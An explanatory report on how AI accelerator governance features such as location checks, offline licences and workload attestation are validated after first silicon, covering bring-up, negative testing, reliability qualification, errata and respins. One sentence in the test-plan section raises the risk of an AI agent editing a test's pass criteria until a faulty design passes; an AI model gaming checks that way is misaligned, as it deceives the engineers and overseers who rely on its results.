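# Testing and security review of AI chip governance features after first silicon, and the cost of rushing them

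## What a chip governance feature is and what it takes to trust one

A governance feature is a function in a chip or its firmware that lets an outside party, such as the manufacturer, a regulator or a foreign government, verify or limit how the owner uses the chip. The chips in question are AI accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run large AI models. A governance feature could let an accelerator prove roughly where it is, stop working when its licence runs out, or sign a record of the computation it has done.

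The most immediate use is export control. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have kept getting them in. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported accelerators. In early December 2026 it was about to be added to the annual defence bill but was not yet law (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

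Using these features in agreements between rival states is more demanding. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include on-chip verification mechanisms, four include kill switches, and three include firmware-enforced licences. Few of these mechanisms are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that the mechanisms treaties need most, such as on-chip metering and hardware enforcement, are the least mature.

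Even location tracking is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The two statements only partly conflict, because Nvidia may well be able to build the feature, but it would still be untested.

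### From source code to volume production

A digital chip starts as source code. Engineers write its logic at register-transfer level (RTL), specifying which values move between which storage elements on each clock tick. They spend months simulating that code because errors are easy to fix while the design is still text. Software then turns the RTL into a network of logic gates and a physical layout. Engineers send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, the patterns it uses to print each layer of the chip, and some months later delivers the first working samples, called first silicon.

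Engineers spend the first weeks with those samples on bring-up, which means getting them to power on, boot and run basic tests. Post-silicon validation takes longer and looks for design errors that simulation missed. There are usually some, because a simulator runs a whole-chip design about a million times slower than the chip itself. When engineers confirm that the chip departs from its specification, they document an erratum. They can then work around it in firmware, accept it, or order a respin, a corrected version of the chip that requires new masks and another wait for the factory. Each version is called a stepping. Once a stepping is good enough, volume production begins, along with provisioning, in which the factory puts an identity, keys and certificates into every chip.

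Public estimates of how long this takes are rough. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that Nvidia does not publish its design timelines, and that some sources give three years from design to rollout for a major architectural change. They guess that getting a new feature into all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then stay useful for frontier AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the engineering work at 18 months to four years for leading firms. Neither source gives a separate figure for outside security review.

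### Three typical features

Location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a known place. A trusted machine there, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip holds, and the server times the round trip. If the round trip takes time *t*, the chip can be no further away than *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose an owner says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply in 8 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 1,200 km of Singapore, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner gains little by delaying replies, because a regulator can assume the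 worst about any chip it cannot place. Faster replies are more of a worry, because some schemes get finer estimates by assuming ordinary internet delays, and an owner with a private fibre line can beat those. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think-tank study of the idea, judged a software-only version feasible and fairly cheap.

Offline licensing makes a chip's performance depend on a digital permit. The licence issuer signs a short message that specifies one chip and an amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot alter, checks that the message contains the chip's device ID, and checks the licence number against the last one it accepted, so that a licence cannot be reused. A meter then measures use. O'Gara and colleagues list several things it could count, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers,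 energy and clock cycles. Clock cycles are easy to track and a fair proxy for training work. When the allowance runs out, a throttle slows or stops the chip until a new licence arrives. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, which unlocks chip functions for customers who buy a licence, though those customers have only money to gain by cheating.

The third feature is attested reporting of workloads. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the code it is running, and a workload report extends this to what the code did. In the simplest version, the chip signs a count of its own operations, which a regulator can compare with the developer's declaration. More detailed certificates would tie a trained model to specific code and data. The regulator also needs every report, because an owner could submit a genuine report of one training run and delete the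 report of another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that a chip which can run only approved firmware might prevent this by leaving the owner no way to delete or withhold a report. They single out the difficulty of recognising model weights and data that an owner may have disguised.

### The parts they share

All three features depend on the same few components, most of which are used just after power-on. The chip first runs its boot ROM, code that is fixed at manufacture and can't be patched. The boot ROM reads the fuses, one-time-programmable bits that permanently hold keys and settings. One of those settings is the life-cycle state, the chip's recorded stage (test, development, production, or return for analysis), which determines what access is open. A chip that leaves the factory still in a development state may give its buyer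 the same debugging tools its designers had.

Next the boot ROM checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and, on chips with rollback protection, that the version is not an old one with known vulnerabilities. Engineers call this sequence secure boot. The small block of hardware and code that carries it out is called the root of trust because every later guarantee depends on it.

The last two parts are the device key and the random number generator. The device key is the private key that authenticates every timed reply and signed report. If an owner can copy it out, a chip in Kuala Lumpur can pose as one in Shenzhen. Because of this threat, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying GPUs by physical quirks of the hardware instead. The method re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small-scale tests. The random number generator matters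 because chips may generate their own keys and some protocols need a nonce, a number used only once. In the licensing design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), the chip issues a random nonce and accepts only a licence made for it. If the generator repeated a nonce, an old licence would work again.

### Where the feature lives

Designers can put a governance feature in new logic, in the boot ROM and fuses, or in firmware for chips already on sale, and this choice determines most of the testing programme.

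| Place | New silicon | Repair after sale | Testing it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New logic | Yes | Only round the edges, in firmware | The full sequence from bring-up to physical attack |
| Boot ROM and fuses | Yes for ROM; fuse settings can wait for provisioning | None | As for new logic, with extra care before tape-out and before anyone blows a fuse |
| Firmware on existing chips | No | Signed update | Code review, key protection, attack tests on the old hardware, failure behaviour |

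Petrie has proposed designs at both ends of the range. An earlier proposal used firmware and the security hardware already on existing chips to provide an off-switch as quickly as possible. The 2025 design builds thousands of small security blocks into the accelerator, each of which blocks essential operations unless they are authorised. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take about 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The larger drawbacks are the wait for a new chip and the need to get the block right the first time.

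A firmware feature avoids that wait, but it inherits any weaknesses in the old chip. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks in which a precisely timed disturbance to the supply voltage makes an unprotected chip accept firmware with no valid signature. Outside reviewers also find it harder to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip. One bad update or stolen signing key could quickly affect every chip in the field. A firmware feature therefore still needs review, secure signing keys and a safe failure mode.

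Two further options require no change to the accelerator. Software on the host computer can produce evidence of what ran, but cannot stop the owner from running something else. A retrofitted device can monitor the accelerator from outside. If that device contains a new chip, the chip needs its own tape-out and bring-up.

### The flexHEG proposal

The fullest design for a feature that rival states could share is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed placing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor, which later versions call the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block it. The processor could also sign a statement that a workload complied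 with the rules without revealing the workload. Its design would be open source. New rules would take effect only with signatures from a quorum, *k* of *n* authorised parties, and the processor could block the accelerator after, say, three months without an update. Owners could always fall back to a permanently approved baseline, such as a cap on cluster size, so that the parties could not use updates to tighten the rules without limit.

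Petrie and Aarne turned the idea into 25 design goals. The system should support guarantees about past and future workloads, resist circumvention, accept only authorised updates, contain no back doors, place little burden on developers, and be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Their rough figures for the burden are an extra cost of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation demands it, and perhaps 20% with high-level political support. An enclosure used to verify past behaviour only needs to show evidence of tampering, but one used to guarantee future behaviour must permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker gets through.

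That last requirement conflicts with another goal, keeping false positives rare. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators. If each enclosure in a cluster of that size raised a false alarm once in ten years, the cluster would lose more than four accelerators a day to false lockout, the disabling of chips whose owner has complied. Because of this risk, designers must decide whether a feature should fail closed, so that the chip stops when a check cannot finish, or fail open, so that it keeps working.

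### Why this is harder than ordinary chip testing

In ordinary validation, the customer wants the chip to work and will report it when it does not, but with a governance feature the customer may be the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much past work on chip security aimed to protect users' secrets from other people, whereas here the users themselves could be the threat. Because users physically have the chip, they can measure its power use, timing or emissions for leaked information (a side channel), disturb it until it makes an error they can exploit (fault injection), or open the package. They can also destroy many chips while learning how to attack them.

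How hard an owner will try to defeat a governance feature depends on the setting. CNAS distinguishes minimally adversarial settings, where attackers spend little and fear discovery, from covertly adversarial ones, where they spend heavily but still hide, and openly adversarial ones, where they no longer care about being discovered. A company evading domestic rules has to involve few people because any of them could blow the whistle, although dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the emissions fraud. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a state cheating on a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists in secret, and thousands once it openly broke the treaty. The number of chips an attacker must defeat also varies. One compromised device may be enough to steal a model, while escaping a licensing scheme could require compromising thousands or millions. A slow, delicate laboratory attack that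 would defeat protections against model theft may therefore be tolerable in a licensing scheme.

Some flaws, such as errors in the boot ROM, will last for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacement with 4 million H100s, which would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. They do not expect the security features of current and next-generation AI chips to be robust. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies, even though both companies have long experience building them.

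The last difficulty is that two states with opposing fears must both believe the result. The verifying state fears a hidden way to bypass the feature, while the state that owns the chips fears a back door for spying or for switching off its data centres. Either might have influenced the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe three options: vet an existing design, develop a new one jointly, or have each bloc supply its own version of the critical parts. They doubt that existing commercial designs would pass, because chip companies hurry products to market and compromise on security testing. They consider open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra a better starting point. In the option with duplicate parts, everything passes through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs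 disagree. This prevents either bloc from using a back door alone, but either could still cause a lockout, so the option poorly suits a state that mainly fears sabotage.

Nobody proposes to wait for perfect security. Petrie and Aarne would accept a system that costs most actors more to defeat than they would gain, and Ansari would accept one where tampering leaves evidence, on the model of nuclear inspections. For location checks, Tavenner reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would require a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They judge that only physical inspections and timed replies pass at present. But they were advising a US regulator, which can run its own landmark servers and question Nvidia directly. Officials in Beijing could do neither, nor could American officials checking a Chinese chip. A successful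 demonstration by the manufacturer would prove very little to them, so the question at every step from first silicon onwards is what evidence would let a sceptical party rely on the chip.

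## Bringing up first silicon and checking that the feature works

In a laboratory, engineers mount each of the first packaged samples of a new chip on a debug board that gives them fine control over its voltages, clocks and settings. They first have to get the chip to power on, which can be hard because most of the debugging hardware inside it works only once the chip is running. Finding a reliable power-on procedure takes a few days to a week, according to *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* (Mishra, Morad and Ziv, 2017).

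Engineers start by switching off everything the chip can run without, typically including power management, the normal firmware boot and security. They then restore these functions one at a time, which can take several more weeks, and check that each clock settles at the right frequency, that the chip reads and writes its memory reliably, and that the boot ROM loads and verifies firmware. GPUs are harder to bring up because, according to *ODIN-Based CPU-GPU Architecture with Replay-Driven Simulation and Emulation* (2026), they depend on complex and often proprietary boot, power and clock sequences that engineers must follow exactly. A governance feature needs secure boot, so it is one of the last functions engineers turn on, and they learn almost nothing about it in the first weeks.

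### From functional tests to real workloads

Engineers next run functional tests, starting with directed tests for particular features and then using random ones to find combinations nobody thought of. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Transforming Silicon Bring-Up*, Colin McKellar of the chip designer Imagination Technologies describes the traditional pattern as two months in the lab followed by four months with the software teams, and says companies now want to launch much faster.

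Random testing on silicon needs its own kind of program. Adir, Copty and colleagues point out in *A Unified Methodology for Pre-Silicon Verification and Post-Silicon Validation* that a test of 10,000 instructions finishes in under a millisecond, while preparing the processor to run it can take more than a minute. IBM therefore uses exercisers, programs that engineers load once and that then generate tests, run them and check the results in an endless loop. On IBM's POWER8 server processor, engineers found half of the post-silicon bugs in the first three months, so this stage lasted more than three months. Finding the cause took six days on average for a severe bug and about ten for the others. Preparation helps speed up this work. Kolan, Mendelson and colleagues report in *Post-Silicon Validation of the IBM POWER9 Processor* that engineers handled 30% more logic bugs on POWER9, the next generation,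 in 20% less time.

Meanwhile, other engineers vary the voltage, temperature and clock speed, and plot where a chip passes and fails. They repeat this on several chips because no two have identical transistors. Mishra and colleagues don't give a separate duration for this work, but in McKellar's account it would fall within the two months in the lab.

System tests with real software take up most of McKellar's four months. Mishra and colleagues describe testing a general-purpose chip for compatibility with more than a dozen operating systems, over 100 peripherals and over 500 applications. An AI accelerator has fewer uses, and its maker can get to them sooner. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes an accelerator that ran AI models within days of the first packaged parts arriving and reached its first data-centre rack in less than half the time of comparable programmes. Microsoft credits this speed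 to extensive modelling before the chip existed. But a running model is weak evidence that a governance feature works, because the model would run just as well on a chip whose licence check accepted everything.

### Why real chips reveal what simulation misses

Some bugs appear only when rare conditions coincide. Mishra and colleagues give the example of two blocks that send messages to a third within one clock cycle of each other, when the third block's queue has only one free slot. The queue overflows and the system eventually crashes. Engineers could easily reproduce this in a simulator if they knew which conditions to set up, but simulation is too slow to find the bug by chance.

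The table compares the options for a chip with a 1 GHz clock. The cycle counts are rough calculations from figures in Mishra and colleagues. The ranges are wide because the paper's speed ratios and boot times imply different speeds.

| Platform | Cycles per day | Time to boot an operating system | Internal signals engineers can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one machine | 90,000 to 2 million | Several years | Practically all |
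| Emulation on special hardware | 10 million to 25 billion | A few hours | Hundreds or thousands |
| Silicon | 86 trillion | Seconds | About 100 |

A thousand simulators running in parallel would manage at most 2 billion cycles a day, which the chip runs in two seconds. Each simulator would get no further than two milliseconds past power-on in that day, but a licence meter has to count correctly for weeks. A 48-bit counter of clock cycles, for instance, would overflow after a little over three days at 1 GHz. Engineers can set a simulated counter close to its limit and watch what happens, but only if they think to test for overflow. On silicon, they can find the error by leaving the chip on until the counter overflows.

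Other bugs don't appear in simulation. *E-QED* (2017) points out that electrical bugs come from the physical circuit and have no counterpart in the RTL. For example, when thousands of arithmetic units start at once, the supply voltage may dip enough for a nearby circuit to store the wrong value.

Emulation fills part of the gap by loading the RTL into reconfigurable hardware, which is fast enough to run real firmware. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) recommends it for long security tests that depend on software, so it suits a licence check and the firmware around it. The chips still need testing in the lab. The OpenTitan project, which develops an open-source root of trust, was running more than 40,000 tests a night and had over 90% test coverage when it froze its design. According to Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023), the project still planned to test a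 small batch of engineering samples before volume production. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes designs that pass their formal checks and boot in emulation but fail because of interactions between firmware, power, security and recovery that nobody wrote down.

### Seeing inside the chip

A failure on silicon is harder to explain than one in simulation, because engineers can see so little of what led to it. Designers add two main debugging aids to the chip. A scan chain links the chip's storage elements into one long line, so engineers can stop the chip and shift out its internal state at that moment. A trace buffer is a small on-chip memory that records a few selected signals on every cycle for a short period.

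Both have to be in the design before tape-out, when nobody knows which bugs will turn up. Adding a missing signal later would take a respin. Mishra and colleagues cite estimates that debug hardware already takes up 20% or more of the chip's area in some designs.

The recording is also very short. A buffer with room for 4,000 cycles would cover 4 microseconds at 1 GHz, but *E-QED* gives typical delays of millions or billions of cycles between an error and its visible effect. By then the buffer has overwritten the useful part. Engineers can make errors show up sooner, for example by reading back every value straight after writing it. POWER8 also had a mode in which the same test ran identically every time, so engineers could rerun a failure, stop the recording at a different point each time and join the pieces. Even a good recording can be ambiguous. *A Post-Silicon Trace Analysis Approach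 for System-on-Chip Protocol Debug* (2020) reports that an earlier method could produce hundreds or thousands of possible histories from one partial trace.

Visibility into a governance feature is also a security problem, because trace hardware that reaches the licence block may expose its keys. Designers therefore have to limit what engineers can see there and lock the debug ports before sale. Engineers may also be tempted to disable the feature while they debug other problems, but tests run with it disabled can't show whether it works or disturbs the rest of the chip.

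### Accelerated life tests

Engineers also need to know whether the chips will still work after years of use, which they check through reliability qualification. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) distinguishes this from functional testing and from the factory's quick test of every unit, and stresses that passing one is no evidence of passing another.

The usual qualification procedure comes from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body. The main test in its *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018, since replaced by a 2025 edition) is high-temperature operating life. Engineers run 77 chips from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at 125 °C or more and at maximum supply voltage, and none of the 231 chips may fail.

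Heat speeds up many forms of wear, and engineers estimate by how much with the Arrhenius equation:

AF = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*<sub>use</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>test</sub>)]

AF is the acceleration factor, *E* is the activation energy (how strongly heat affects a given kind of failure), *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts and normal use at 55 °C, JEDEC gets a factor of 78.6, so a 1,000-hour test represents nine years of use. At 0.4 electronvolts, the factor is about 12 and the same test represents only 1.4 years. If the chip normally ran at 85 °C, the factor would be about 10 even at 0.7 electronvolts, and the test would represent little more than a year. Petrie and Aarne expect older accelerators to stay useful for roughly three or four years, so manufacturers need other evidence for the remaining years, such as wear tests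 on the manufacturing process.

More staff would not shorten the test because the chips have to spend 1,000 hours in the oven. AI agents would not shorten it either. Wang expects better tools to help analyze traces and choose tests, but they can't make a chip age faster. Doubling the number of chips to 462 and running them for 500 hours would give the same total of chip-hours, but it would miss a fault that appears after 700 hours. A hotter oven may cause failures that would never happen in use. Higher voltage is more promising, and JEDEC allows it to shorten tests for some kinds of wear. For a redesigned chip in an already qualified family, JEDEC also accepts one lot instead of three, which reduces the number of chips needed but not the test time.

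A licence check may add a slower test if the chip keeps its last licence number in rewritable flash-type memory. For such memory, JEDEC calls for up to 500 hours of repeated writing, then a bake of up to 1,000 hours to see whether the memory keeps its data. The bake has to follow the writing, so the two steps can take nine weeks.

Even if all 231 chips pass, engineers can be only 90% confident that the failure rate under these conditions is at most 1%. In a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, a 1% failure rate would mean 160 chips failing.

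### Testing that the chip refuses

Most functional tests check that a chip does what it should when given valid input. A licence check must also reject invalid licences, and a faulty check that accepted everything would still pass every test that used a valid licence. Engineers therefore need a large set of negative tests, using licences that were issued for another chip, altered, signed with the wrong key or already used on the chip.

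IBM's exercisers would miss some of these failures. They find many errors by running the same test several times and comparing the results, but a chip that accepts the same forged licence every time gives consistent results. The engineers need an independent program that works out the correct answer to each test from the licence rules. IBM left such reference models out of its exercisers because a model of a whole processor would be too slow and complicated, but the rules for a licence are short enough that this objection hardly applies.

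Rare errors also matter more. Mishra and colleagues treat a failure as reproducible if it reliably appears once in a few runs, but an owner trying to cheat can make far more attempts. At 100 attempts a second, the owner would need less than three hours on average to find an error that lets through one bad licence in a million.

Resets and power cuts are another weak point, because accepting a licence takes several steps. If the chip adds the new allowance before recording the licence number and the power fails in between, the owner may be able to use the licence again. If the chip records the number first, an honest owner can lose a valid licence. The designers have to make the two changes take effect together, and the test engineers have to cut the power at many moments to check that they do. Firmware updates need the same testing, since an update might reset the meter, erase the last licence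 number or briefly leave the check switched off.

At cluster scale, even very rare false refusals add up. If 16,000 accelerators each check a licence once a day, they make 5.8 million checks a year. To show with 95% confidence that the cluster would have fewer than one false refusal a year, engineers need about 17.5 million checks without a failure. This follows from the rule of three, which says that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. On 100 chips, with 10 milliseconds per check, the trials would take half an hour. If each check had to follow a fresh power-on lasting a minute, they would take four months on 100 chips or 12 days on 1,000.

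But the rule holds only if the trials resemble real use. Testing chips one by one would miss a fault that appears only when thousands of them renew their licences together, or when the licence server comes back after an outage. Microsoft designed Maia 200 for clusters of up to 6,144 accelerators, so a test on a few boards would leave much untested.

### A test plan for a licence check

The plan below is an example for the offline licence described earlier. It assumes 100 sample chips, 10 milliseconds per check and one minute per power cycle. The numbers of trials are judgements, and a manufacturer and a regulator would need to agree on them.

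| Test | Pass criterion | Time without failures |
|---|---|---|
| One million valid licences | The chip accepts every one and adds exactly the stated allowance | Minutes |
| One billion invalid licences, some with a single deliberate fault and the rest with random changes | No acceptances, no change to the allowance, and the chip still accepts a valid licence afterwards | 28 hours |
| Metering of real workloads, including idle periods, changes of clock speed and one run lasting several days | The count is within 1% of an independent measurement, and the throttle engages when the allowance reaches zero | One week |
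| One million power cuts and resets during licence renewal and metering | No licence counts twice, no valid licence disappears, and the meter never loses more than one second of use | One week |
| Every supported firmware update, with interruptions, plus attempts to install old versions | The allowance and last licence number survive, the chip refuses old versions with known flaws, and no work runs before the check is active | About a day |
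| A tenth of the invalid licences and power cuts, at each of the four extremes of rated voltage and temperature | The same results as at normal settings | Three days |
| A 1,000-chip cluster running real training jobs, with simultaneous renewals and server outages | No false refusals in 17.5 million checks | 30 days, at one check per chip every two and a half minutes |
| Valid, invalid and metering tests before and after the 1,000-hour life test, with the feature active in the oven | No change in any of the 231 chips | Six weeks, alongside the other tests |

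The tests on 100 chips take just under three weeks if nothing fails. Something probably will fail, and at POWER8's average of six to ten days per bug, explaining the failures could easily take longer than running the tests. Early samples are also scarce, so the cluster test may have to wait for a larger batch.

Engineers should record the stepping, firmware version and settings with every result, because a firmware fix in week ten can invalidate a test from week three. Wang proposes tracking which parts of the design each result depends on, so that engineers can rerun only the affected tests after a change. When the dependencies are unclear, they would rerun every test. Wang would also prevent any AI agent that proposes fixes from changing the pass criteria, since it might otherwise edit a test until the design passed.

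Two rival states could apply the same principle by agreeing on the criteria before first silicon arrives. Most of the negative tests need no secret key, so the verifying state could run them itself on chips it chose. Passing those tests would be good evidence against accidental errors but almost none against a deliberate back door. If a chip accepted any licence containing one secret 64-bit number, a lab trying 10,000 numbers a second would need 58 million years to try them all. To rule out a back door, the verifying state would have to examine the design and then check that the chip matches it.

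## Deciding whether to patch, accept or remake a faulty chip

If tests show that a chip sometimes accepts a forged licence, engineers first find the cause. The manufacturer can then correct the behaviour in firmware, publish a workaround, switch the faulty function off, or order a respin, which changes the chip's wiring and sometimes its transistors too. Manufacturers usually handle an ordinary bug with the cheapest option that keeps customers happy, but doing so is risky with a governance feature because some customers would prefer to keep the bug.

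### What each option involves

A patch is the quickest repair. On Intel and AMD processors it can even change microcode, the built-in code that breaks complicated instructions into simpler steps. Manufacturers had a strong reason to develop this ability after 1994, when a bug in the Pentium's division circuit led to a recall that cost $475 million, according to the computer scientist Smruti Sarangi. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) explains that each patch contains replacement steps and a set of triggers. When the processor reaches a faulty instruction, a trigger diverts it from the permanent microcode to the replacement. The patch sits in a small on-chip memory that is erased when the power goes off, so the motherboard firmware or the operating system has to reload it every time the machine starts.

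In a data centre, the owner controls both of those, and an owner who wanted to keep the bug could leave out the patch. To prevent this, the chip has to block useful work until it has loaded the patch, or include its patch version in its attestation so that the verifier can stop trusting unpatched chips.

A documented workaround depends even more on the owner's cooperation. In a July 2026 errata list for its Core Series 3 processors, Intel (2026) tells programmers to follow a set procedure when one processor rewrites code that another is running. Programmers do so because they want their software to work. For the same reason, an owner would follow a workaround for false lockouts, but has no reason to follow one that closes a loophole.

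Manufacturers can also disable a faulty function. In August 2014 Intel announced a bug in its transactional memory instructions, which help programs share data between processor cores, and turned the instructions off with a microcode update. OSDev Wiki's *CPU Bugs* dates a corrected revision of the chip to that November. In the meantime, customers had a processor that worked except for that one function. If a manufacturer disabled a faulty licence check, the verifying state would lose the whole feature, although the chip's owner would lose nothing.

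The remaining option is to remake the chip, which is called a respin. Factories build a chip's transistors first and then add many layers of metal wiring above them. In a metal-layer respin, engineers keep the transistors and change the wiring, often to connect spare gates that they scattered across the design for this purpose. The factory needs new masks only for the layers that change, and it can start from wafers it set aside after building their transistors. In a full respin, engineers change the transistors too, so the factory needs new masks for most or all layers and has to start from blank wafers.

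A mask set for the 3-nanometre process costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025), and a single respin can wipe out a product cycle. For a popular accelerator, the delay would cost far more than the masks. A $30 million mask set would cost as much as 1,000 accelerators at the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues assumed for an H100. A vendor selling 100,000 a month at that price would postpone $9 billion of sales during a three-month respin.

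The main advantage of a metal-layer respin is therefore that it saves time. If a factory took four months to make the whole chip and spent half of that on the transistors, starting from stored wafers with finished transistors would save two months. Actual times depend on the process and on how much the factory prioritizes the customer's wafers. Engineers also have to rerun the affected tests after either kind of respin.

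### How often the first version is good enough

Siemens, which sells chip-design software, has surveyed engineers with the Wilson Research Group since 2007. The survey includes a question about first-silicon success, meaning that the first version of a chip was good enough for production. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports the latest rate, 5%. The table adds earlier figures from two Semiconductor Engineering articles, *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* and *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*. It excludes FPGAs, which customers can reconfigure after manufacture.

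| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule | How Siemens found participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical before 2022 | About 30% | About two-thirds | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 67% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% | Siemens' accounts differ |
| 2026 | 5% | Most | Commercial provider of screened participants |

The 5% figure comes from a small sample. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 320 participants working on chips other than FPGAs, so about 16 of them reported success. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be from 3% to 8%. Even 8% would be a clear fall from 14.4%. Siemens does not claim to know the cause, but the mix of projects may explain part of the fall. Many of the 2026 participants worked on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right first time.

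Comparisons with earlier years are weaker. In *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), Siemens says that it stopped recruiting from industry lists in 2024, and warns against treating figures from before and after the change as describing the same population. It also says that unusually many people skipped some of the 2024 questions. But Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes that year's participants as a random sample from industry lists. If that description is right, even the 2024 and 2026 figures are not cleanly comparable. Siemens also has a commercial interest in alarming figures, since it sells tools for finding bugs before tape-out, although it says it kept its own customer list out of the 2024 sample.

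The vast majority of the 2026 participants reported several versions before production. Manufacturers had probably planned some of these. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another supplier of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for up to four respins. Such a company would count in the survey as missing first-silicon success even if everything went to plan.

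Logic errors are the most common cause of respins. For 2022, SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield as the next four. In 2026, survey participants also blamed firmware, safety and security problems. One respin can have several causes.

None of this shows how likely a governance feature is to need a respin. A chip may need one because it draws too much power, even though its licence check works, and another may go into production without a respin despite a security hole that nobody looked for.

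Schirrmeister, citing the 2024 survey, attributed 70% of respins to design errors that came from changes in the specification. Part of the specification for a governance feature would come from a law or treaty, so a respin becomes more likely if negotiators are still arguing about what a licence should measure when the designers finish.

AI may improve these odds. Siemens reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated. Chips that had reached silicon by then had also gone through much of their design with weaker AI than engineers have now. The 5% figure is therefore poor evidence of what the best current agents could achieve.

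### Most known bugs stay in the chip

Manufacturers also sell chips with bugs they know about. *RemembERR*, a database from researchers at ETH Zurich, lists 1,128 distinct errata that Intel and AMD published for their processors between 2008 and 2022, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Some bugs persisted through 11 processor generations. Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9% of its errata and AMD none for 28.1%, or about 375 bugs between them. The share never fixed in the silicon may be higher or lower, because a later stepping can correct a bug that has no workaround, and a bug with a workaround may never be corrected.

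Almost half of the errata (49%) appear only when two or more kinds of trigger occur together. The most frequent triggers are changes to configuration registers, moves between power states, and power throttling. A licence check has to keep working through all of these, and may itself rely on throttling.

Intel's errata lists are a better guide to how rarely it changes the silicon. Intel marks 36 of the 37 errata for the Core Series 3 "No Fix", meaning it has no plans to fix them. It marks the other, a system hang, as fixed, but it also uses that label for repairs in firmware or software.

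Many of the 36 hardly matter to an ordinary customer. Seven, for example, concern performance counters that may give wrong totals. Those errors would matter to a governance feature that metered use with such a counter, because an undercount would give the owner extra computation and an overcount could cause a false lockout. Before reusing an existing circuit, designers should reread its errata with the new purpose in mind.

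A bug can also switch a function off without anyone noticing. In the first version of AmpereOne, a server processor, a hardware bug disabled a prefetcher, a circuit that fetches data before a program needs it, under certain conditions. *Performance Verification of the AmpereOne CPU Core* (2026) explains that engineers missed the bug before the first chips were made because it fell between two separate verification efforts. A disabled licence check can be harder to notice than a disabled prefetcher, which slows the processor, because an accelerator may run slightly faster without the check. Engineers therefore have to test that the check is active in every operating mode.

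Other bugs take years to appear. Tom's Hardware's *Bug Forces Intel to Halt Sapphire Rapids Shipments* mentions that AMD's EPYC Rome server processors crash after 1,044 days of continuous running. Engineers could not have found this bug by running a chip for a few months.

### Twelve steppings of Sapphire Rapids

Repeated respins do not remove all errata either. Intel planned to launch Sapphire Rapids, a large server processor, in 2021. It postponed the chip several times, and in 2022 it asked for more time to validate different system configurations, according to TechRadar's *Intel Xeon Sapphire Rapids suffers another unwelcome setback*.

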